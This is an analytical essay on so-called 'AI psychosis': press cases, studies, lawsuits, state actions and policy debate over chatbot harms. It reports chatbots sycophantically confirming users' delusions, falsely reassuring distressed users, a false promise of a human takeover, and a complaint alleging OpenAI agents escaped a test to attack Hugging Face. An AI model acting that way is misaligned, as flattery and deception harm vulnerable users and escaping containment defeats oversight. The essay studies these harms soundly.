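Major newspapers had covered both Irwin and Brooks before they sued, so the first reports about them did not depend on a legal complaint. The Wall Street Journal published Julie Jargon's profile of Irwin, *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse*, on 20 July 2025. According to Jargon (2025), Irwin, who is on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory, and it told him the theory was sound. When he showed signs of distress, it assured him he was fine. He went into hospital twice in May with manic episodes. The admission cited in the headline is weak evidence, because a chatbot that agrees too readily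 will also agree that it did wrong.

Hill and Freedman's *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), which The New York Times published on 8 August, is about Brooks, a corporate recruiter. He spent 300 hours over 21 days in May talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Hill and Freedman report that he had no history of mental illness. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He contacted cybersecurity agencies, thought he was under surveillance, and gave up the belief only when another chatbot, Google's Gemini, contradicted it. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update to GPT-4o at the end of April, before these conversations began, so withdrawing it had not solved the problem.

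The two profiles concentrate on how a conversation goes wrong, whereas CNN's article builds towards Shamblin's death. The survivors could tell reporters what they had believed and how they stopped believing it, while Shamblin's parents had only the logs and a note to share.

### Where the phrase came from

The idea that chatbots might feed delusions is older than the lawsuits. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He noted that writing to ChatGPT feels like writing to a person, and that people can speculate paranoidly about how it works because its inner workings are obscure. After the first cases reached the press, *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) called the hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient".

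Østergaard seems to deserve credit only for the hypothesis, though people often credit him with the phrase "AI psychosis" as well. In *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, a history of the term, Lehrer (2026) dates its first uses to 2025 and finds no single person or outlet credited with it. An early dated example is "The Emerging Problem of 'AI Psychosis'", which the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei published in Psychology Today on 21 July 2025, the day after Jargon's profile of Irwin. Wei put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests it was already in use. Futurism had used the close variant "ChatGPT psychosis" in June.

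The phrase "AI psychosis" spread quickly. By 21 August, The Washington Post was explaining it to readers in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also carried. Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychologist, told the paper that the term was not in any diagnostic manual but that the pattern behind it was real. A month later, O'Toole (2025) posted *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, saying the term had "emerged recently" but not who coined it. By the following spring, it was among Macquarie Dictionary's *Words to Watch March 2026* (2026), and people were using it as a joke. Lehrer went to an "AI Psychosis Summit" on 30 April expecting a discussion, but an obscene deepfake video was playing when he arrived.

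The phrase "AI psychosis" was in general use before the seven suits, so the lawyers did not need to promote it. Their release refers to "AI delusions". People have also applied the phrase to earlier cases that it hardly describes. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) lists Setzer and Raine among the best-known instances of what people call AI psychosis. But the Raines' complaint is about a suicidal boy and a chatbot that answered his questions, and it doesn't depend on his having lost touch with reality.

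### Psychosis, delusion and the three survivors

Psychosis is, roughly, a loss of the ability to tell what is real. Its main symptoms are hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking. Nielsen and Osler point out that the major diagnostic manuals usually leave the word undefined. The manuals do define delusion, which the American manual, the DSM-5, describes as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Religious conviction and conspiracy theories are well-known problems for that definition, but it is specific enough to apply to the cases.

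Irwin's account fits the phrase "AI psychosis" best. He believed he had made a discovery that let him bend time, and he became so ill that he needed hospital care. Jain says in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) that Irwin was repeatedly held against his will. But Jargon reported that he had mania, a state of extreme energy and elevated mood that can bring grandiose delusions. Later accounts refer to psychosis instead. Olson, summarising the lawsuit, wrote of a "psychotic episode", and the Journal's entry in the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* says he went to hospital "for psychosis". The terms can overlap, but readers of the later accounts would not know that doctors had been treating manic episodes.

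It is hard to say whether Brooks's belief in the formula was "fixed". He doubted it throughout, repeatedly asked for reassurance, and dropped it when Gemini disagreed. But ChatGPT had given him apparent confirmation for three weeks, so his belief had met little of the conflicting evidence that the definition calls for. His fear of surveillance looks more like ordinary paranoia in the clinical sense. A diagnosis of delusional disorder requires delusions that last at least a month, and his episode seems to have been shorter.

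About Madden there is too little to go on. The lawyers' release gives her age, state and court, and nothing about what she believed.

James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, made this objection in general terms to Wired in September 2025, in remarks O'Toole passed on to the mailing list. Reported cases almost all involve delusions, and MacCabe saw "no evidence" that AI affects the other features of psychosis. He preferred the term "AI delusional disorder", though even that may claim too much in Brooks's case.

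### How it might work

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism to which both the user and the software contribute. The user first learns to trust the chatbot by using it for dull, useful tasks. The conversation then turns personal or philosophical, more easily if the user is lonely or under stress, and the user begins to treat the chatbot as a person. The chatbot is sycophantic, so it endorses the user's odd idea. It can also invent supporting detail, because it sometimes produces plausible but false statements, which engineers call hallucination (unrelated to the psychiatric symptom). The user returns with more conviction, gets more endorsement, sleeps less and sees fewer people who might object.

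Olisaeloka and colleagues call this pathway provisional and say that an illness that has already begun could also drive the heavy use. Their evidence comes partly from press coverage. Their leading example, a man who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and thought he had invented a world-changing formula, is evidently Brooks, and their source is a CTV News report on his lawsuit. A reader who sees his case in a newspaper, a court filing and a psychiatric journal might mistake it for three separate cases.

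Tests of chatbots support the part of the account that concerns the software. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated conversations, modelled on press reports, in which every model tested reinforced the user's delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Because the users were simulated, these tests cannot show whether chatbots make people ill, which would require evidence from patients.

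Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for cases of AI psychosis in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care, and kept those with a psychotic diagnosis whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 cases, 17 of which were first psychotic episodes. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

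The two survivors whom the newspapers made famous had no psychiatric history, which is much of why their stories were alarming, but they would belong to the rarest of those groups. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 24 had already had outpatient treatment. The study also offers less support for blaming GPT-4o than it might appear to. Although 24 of the 28 interactions entered the notes after that model's release in May 2024, more than half the study period fell after that date, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

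### A media label?

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, has said that what doctors see in emergency departments "seems very different" from what worries the popular press. In its account of his work, Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) calls the term a media label for several distinct phenomena. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, write that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions.

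Nielsen and Osler object that writers apply "AI psychosis" to anything from receiving messages from angels to falling in love with a chatbot, which risks treating fairly ordinary behaviour as illness. Someone who has grown too fond of ChatGPT may not want to tell a doctor or a relative if it would be called "psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues urge caution partly because of stigma and partly because the phrase implies that AI causes psychosis. They use "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon. But they also think a familiar name could prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use, and they see something new in a technology that helps to develop a delusion. Unlike a film in which a viewer sees a secret message, a chatbot can answer the person's questions about it.

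The objection that "AI psychosis" is a media invention is about half right. Headlines spread the phrase, but a psychiatrist had proposed the hypothesis two years earlier, and doctors have since found a small number of patients who fit it. The objection is stronger against the word "psychosis" than against the claim that the phrase describes a real problem.

Jain has come to a similar position. She told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the right term is "AI-facilitated delusions". This drops the broader diagnosis and meets MacCabe's complaint. It keeps the accusation, because "facilitated" still has the chatbot contributing to the harm, as a lawyer suing its maker would want. Her organisation has been less strict. Its page on the seven cases speaks of "AI delusional disorders", and recommends both a Wired article attacking the popular label and a video, featuring Jain, called *We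 Investigated AI Psychosis. What We Found Will Shock You.*

### Two hundred and fifty people, or half a million

Jain estimates that about 250 people have contacted her group since Garcia did in May 2024, and that roughly 80% of them are men. These people described self-harm, suicide, emotional dependency, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as well as delusions, and they themselves attributed these to a chatbot. The total is therefore not a count of AI psychosis cases, though reporters could easily take it for one. It also includes only people who had heard of the group, which became well known through the same coverage that the figure now supports.

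The share of men is just as hard to interpret. In its summary, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism says that chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men", but that does not follow from who contacts a lawyer. It is also unclear how the estimate counts a mother who calls about her son, as Garcia did.

OpenAI's figure is much larger. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, Au Yeung and colleagues work this out as:

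800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

The figure of half a million people a week comes from OpenAI itself, but it counts people whose conversations look like psychiatric emergencies, not people harmed by ChatGPT. As with the company's estimate of suicidal conversations, some of these people would have been ill without chatbots, and the figure doesn't separate those whom ChatGPT made worse from those it didn't affect or persuaded to see a doctor. A method that wrongly flagged just one ordinary user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false cases. It could also miss real ones, since a long conversation about a mathematical formula, like Brooks's, might not look like a psychiatric emergency.

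Bergson and colleagues say their rate, 28 of 215,712 patients (0.013%), "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two are hardly comparable. OpenAI's percentage is five times as high and describes a week of conversations among the general public, while the Bergson figure covers more than three years of doctors' notes on people already in mental health care. To measure harm, researchers would need to follow heavy chatbot users and similar people who aren't heavy users, and compare how many in each group become ill.

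## How the cases were used in the debate over companion chatbots

Politicians and campaigners used the cases before anyone had measured how often chatbots harm people. On 16 September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee about their sons. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the advocacy group whose parents' guide Fortune had used a year earlier, also testified. His written statement cites the two New York Times articles that had made the boys' cases known.

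### From the newspaper to the official record

Torney told the senators in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that chatbots posed a danger to children "with real harm already documented". A footnote to that passage cites Roose's article on Setzer and Hill's on Raine, along with an NPR report on another lawsuit, a federal inquiry and announcements by state attorneys general. But neither Roose nor Hill concluded that a chatbot caused a death, so their articles document less than Torney implies.

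His summary of the Raine case is also harsher than Hill's. He writes that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with Adam instead of trying to redirect the conversation. Hill writes that ChatGPT often redirected Adam but did the opposite at some of the worst moments.

Torney counts ChatGPT as an "AI companion" whenever someone uses it for emotional support. That reasonably describes how Raine came to use it, but the term then covers both niche role-play apps and a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A law against companions for children could have very different effects depending on which its drafters meant.

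Torney's best evidence came from a kind of test that other researchers can repeat, and it did not depend on either death. Working with a Stanford psychiatry lab, Common Sense Media's testers posed as 14-year-olds and talked to Meta's chatbot. When their messages clearly involved self-harm or suicide, the chatbot responded appropriately in only about one conversation in five. Torney says The Washington Post reviewed the testing and that many of the results were independently corroborated.

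In December a large group of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They listed the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, without names, among the tragedies in which reports had "implicated" AI. They cited NPR for the California death and Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case for the Florida death. The order only summarises Garcia's allegations, although it looks like the strongest source in the letter.

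Much of the letter's other evidence also comes from the press, including Jargon's profile of Irwin and the article on Brooks by Hill and Freedman. The letter quotes seven lines from chatbots, but their footnote numbers appear to be two too low, so three of the quotations point to a medical report on bromide poisoning. A careful reader could work out the right sources, but this is weak documentation for a letter that threatens legal action. The letter asks for 16 safeguards, including outside audits, permanent on-screen warnings and a way to recall a chatbot that its maker cannot make safe.

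### Two bills and an age limit

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, as the first state law of its kind. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to software. The statute names neither boy, but it is directly connected with Setzer because its author, state senator Steve Padilla, campaigned for it alongside Garcia. Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, more than two months before Adam Raine died, so Raine's death cannot have prompted it. His parents sued only weeks before the final votes.

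The federal GUARD Act followed the hearing more closely. Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal six weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a Senate bill from that month that would ban AI companions for minors. Hawley had heard both parents testify, so the hearing and the bill are linked by more than timing, but this does not show that the parents' testimony changed his mind.

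The day after Hawley introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, but didn't name Setzer or Raine. This is unusually direct evidence that news coverage influenced a company's decision, though several lawsuits and a possible federal ban also gave Character.AI reasons to act.

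### The states sue OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits in their own courts. Oregon followed on 17 November. Texas has also sued OpenAI over a chatbot that the state calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

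In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the eight suits of 14 October and found long identical passages and shared lawyers. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice.

A state that sues over misleading safety claims doesn't generally have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death. It can use a death as an example of a risk that the company played down. The objection to single-cause explanations is a serious problem for the Raines, but it matters less in a state's suit of this kind.

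The attorneys general have been less careful in public. *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, states that ChatGPT conversations "have precipitated youth suicides", which no court has found. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the suit arose from incidents across the country, not from any in his state, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OPB's article mentions neither Setzer nor Raine. On this evidence, Oregon's suit is linked to those cases only in a general way.

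The states also had a legal model that did not come from the two boys' cases. They had recently won $942 million from Meta with similar consumer protection claims, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, still used the language of the companion debate, accusing ChatGPT of pretending to be users' "fake friend". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including ChatGPT for Teens, a version it introduced in August. Oregon alleges that a teenager can easily get around these protections, and that the teen version did not alert parents to questions about suicide.

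ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported California's suit the day before Oregon's, and this timing is the California suit's only evident link to the two boys. The California Attorney General's *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* opens with a cyberattack in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

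### From news reports to simulated users

To test how chatbots respond to a developing crisis, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 18 cases from news reports, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Setzer's case came from an Associated Press report and Raine's from The Guardian, though neither name appears in the table of cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5 model reduced each case to what the chatbot had done and what had happened to the person. It then wrote five new versions for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income:

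18 cases × 24 groups × 5 versions = 2,160 scenarios

GPT-5 also wrote the simulated users' messages, which became more alarming with each stage. Four models answered them, and a smaller OpenAI model judged whether each reply would make further harm more or less likely. It rated about 37% of the replies as harmful. In the suicide scenarios, it rated 91.9% of GPT-5's replies as helpful. It judged that Euryale, a model popular for companion and role-play apps, made the situation worse 58.7% of the time.

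GPT-5 did better when the danger was obvious. Across all conditions, 76.4% of its replies helped at the first stage and 93.0% at the fourth. This fits Barron's finding that Character.AI's chatbot resisted explicit talk of suicide but missed the euphemism. However, another OpenAI model judged the replies, and the researchers left out the standing instructions that companies add to their products, so the scores are a poor guide to how safe any particular app is.

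The paper says that chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to severe harm in all 18 cases, but its list does not support that. One "case" is a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. Two men appear twice, under different conditions. Raine's entry keeps the words "allegedly" and "family claims", but Setzer's states as fact that the chatbot's messages encouraged self-harm. So the disputed "come home" exchange became part of the template for 120 invented scenarios.

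The circularity does little harm to the test itself, because the test needs plausible conversations more than true ones and the researchers acknowledge that their cases reflect what gets reported. It would be a problem if someone cited the study as independent confirmation that a chatbot caused Setzer's death.

### Children, products and speech

Common Sense Media wants to keep minors from using AI companions and has petitioned Meta to switch them off for everyone under 18. Torney argues that teenagers are especially eager for approval, and that a companion gives it without limit and without the friction of a real friendship. He compares chatbots to toys, which companies can't sell to children without safety testing. The comparison is persuasive because it puts the burden of proof on the seller, so a parent can accept it without knowing what caused Sewell Setzer's death. But a ban limited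 to companion apps would not have covered Raine's use of ChatGPT or helped the six adults in the lawsuits of November 2025. It would also take companions away from teenagers who have nobody else to talk to, some of whom might turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead.

The Tech Justice Law Project would leave companion chatbots on the market but hold their makers liable for the design. By Bernard and Hendrix's count, the group had brought a dozen suits against OpenAI before it filed four more on 14 October 2026. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, it accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This approach is attractive because it protects adults as well as children and places the duty on the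 company, which can read the warning signs in its own data and change the software. The difficulty is that families must still prove causation separately for each death.

The free-speech group FIRE thinks this approach would make chatbots worse for everyone. Its *The case for treating adults as adults* responds to news reports of the suits by adult users. It argues that companies would have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable customers, putting every adult "on suicide watch". Courts have long refused to hold rappers or broadcasters liable for what their audiences went on to do, and FIRE sees no reason to treat chatbots differently. It also recalls how the alarm over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion came to look foolish.

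FIRE is right that companies will be tempted to refuse all conversations about suicide, including those with novelists or widows, if they may have to pay damages over any of them. The comparison with songs is weaker, because a song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot writes its replies to a particular person who may have just described a plan to die. Some safeguards would also leave adults free to discuss anything, such as a rule against chatbots falsely promising that a human is taking over, as ChatGPT did to Zane Shamblin.

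### John Oliver and Techdirt

The comedian John Oliver discussed the cases in a 2026 episode of *Last Week Tonight* on AI chatbots. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* is a long reply to the episode. By Techdirt's account, Oliver blamed chatbot companies for several suicides, including Raine's, called the companies "suicide enablers", and said they had rushed their products to market. He saw their later safety changes as a tacit admission that the products had not been ready.

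Techdirt objects that Oliver dwelt on suicide methods, gave each death a single cause and made people with AI companions look ridiculous. The first two complaints match suicide-prevention bodies' advice to journalists, and Oliver's jokes do not excuse ignoring it. Techdirt is less careful when it generalises that users in the suicide lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot. In Raine's case, the claim that his suicidal thoughts began years earlier comes from OpenAI's court filing, which is as untested as his parents' complaint.

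According to the reply, chatbots have also become much better at recognising suicidal users, which is evidence that their makers are not wilfully blind. GPT-5's scores in the simulations are consistent with an improvement. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that Character.AI added suicide-prevention features only after a lawsuit, so one would also expect the improvements if Oliver were right that companies needed outside pressure.

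Techdirt's most important point is that the lawsuits leave out people who say chatbots helped them. Oliver cited a study in which one in eight young people had used chatbots for mental health support, but he did not mention that over 90% of those users called it helpful. In one of several testimonials that Techdirt adds, a person said ChatGPT had saved their life because they could say they were suicidal without anyone calling the police. Thirty users of the companion app Replika also credited it with saving their lives, apparently in the same student survey that Hill had cited.

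These reports are good evidence that many people value the conversations, and that some will tell a chatbot what they would hide from a doctor. Anyone proposing a ban should consider what these people would lose. The reports are much weaker evidence that chatbots improve mental health, because nobody knows how the same young people would have done if they had talked to a friend, called a helpline or done nothing. A sycophantic chatbot is also likely to get good ratings whether or not it helps. Allan Brooks, for example, would probably have called ChatGPT helpful for most of the three weeks in which it was confirming his delusion.

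Surveys are also bad at detecting rare disasters, and they can't include users who have died. If a chatbot contributed to the death of one user in 100,000, a survey of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it. "It saved my life" is the same kind of causal claim as "ChatGPT killed my son" and is just as hard to check. Techdirt does call the testimonials anecdotal.

The disagreement is sharpest over Nomi, a companion app whose chatbots try to stay in character even when a user is in distress. Its founder, Alex Cardinell, argues that users confide in a Nomi because they trust it, and that suddenly switching to a scripted hotline message could destroy that trust when it matters most. Techdirt agrees, and notes that some people find such messages cold or fear that a helpline will send the police. It says that Nomi refers users to crisis services when needed, and warns that California's law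 could drive such apps out of the market by requiring chatbots to break character.

Cardinell may be right about some adults. But Setzer's chatbot also rarely broke character, and it responded to what may have been his goodbye with more romantic messages. Staying in character is safe only if the software can detect when the user has stopped role-playing, and the simulations suggest that models are worst at recognising distress in its early stages. California's requirement for reminders every three hours applies to children, so the law's main drawback for adults who know they are talking to software is a crisis referral that some will not want.

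In the comments on the article, a reader with first-aid training asked how a chatbot company could be liable for declining to give advice or for referring someone to a doctor. The author replied that such a claim would probably fail in the end but might survive a motion to dismiss, which could be enough to make a small company settle. Garcia's case, which was much stronger, settled after a judge refused to dismiss most of it.

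### Use, worry and changed minds

None of this shows whether the coverage changed public opinion. To find out, researchers could give randomly chosen people different reports of the same death, one blaming the chatbot and one describing several possible causes, and then compare their views. They could also question the same people before and after a major story. The polls that campaigners and officials have cited used neither method.

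Torney's most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions, more than half of them regularly. Three months later, the attorneys general repeated the number as the share who had interacted with "an AI chatbot", a much broader category that would include a teenager asking ChatGPT about algebra. Torney also reports that only 37% of parents knew their teenager was using AI chatbots, but this figure doesn't measure how many approved.

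The attorneys general cite one figure as evidence of concern, from an April 2024 poll in which 72% of parents worried about AI's effect on their children. The poll was published six months before Garcia sued Character.AI, so coverage of her son's death cannot explain the result.
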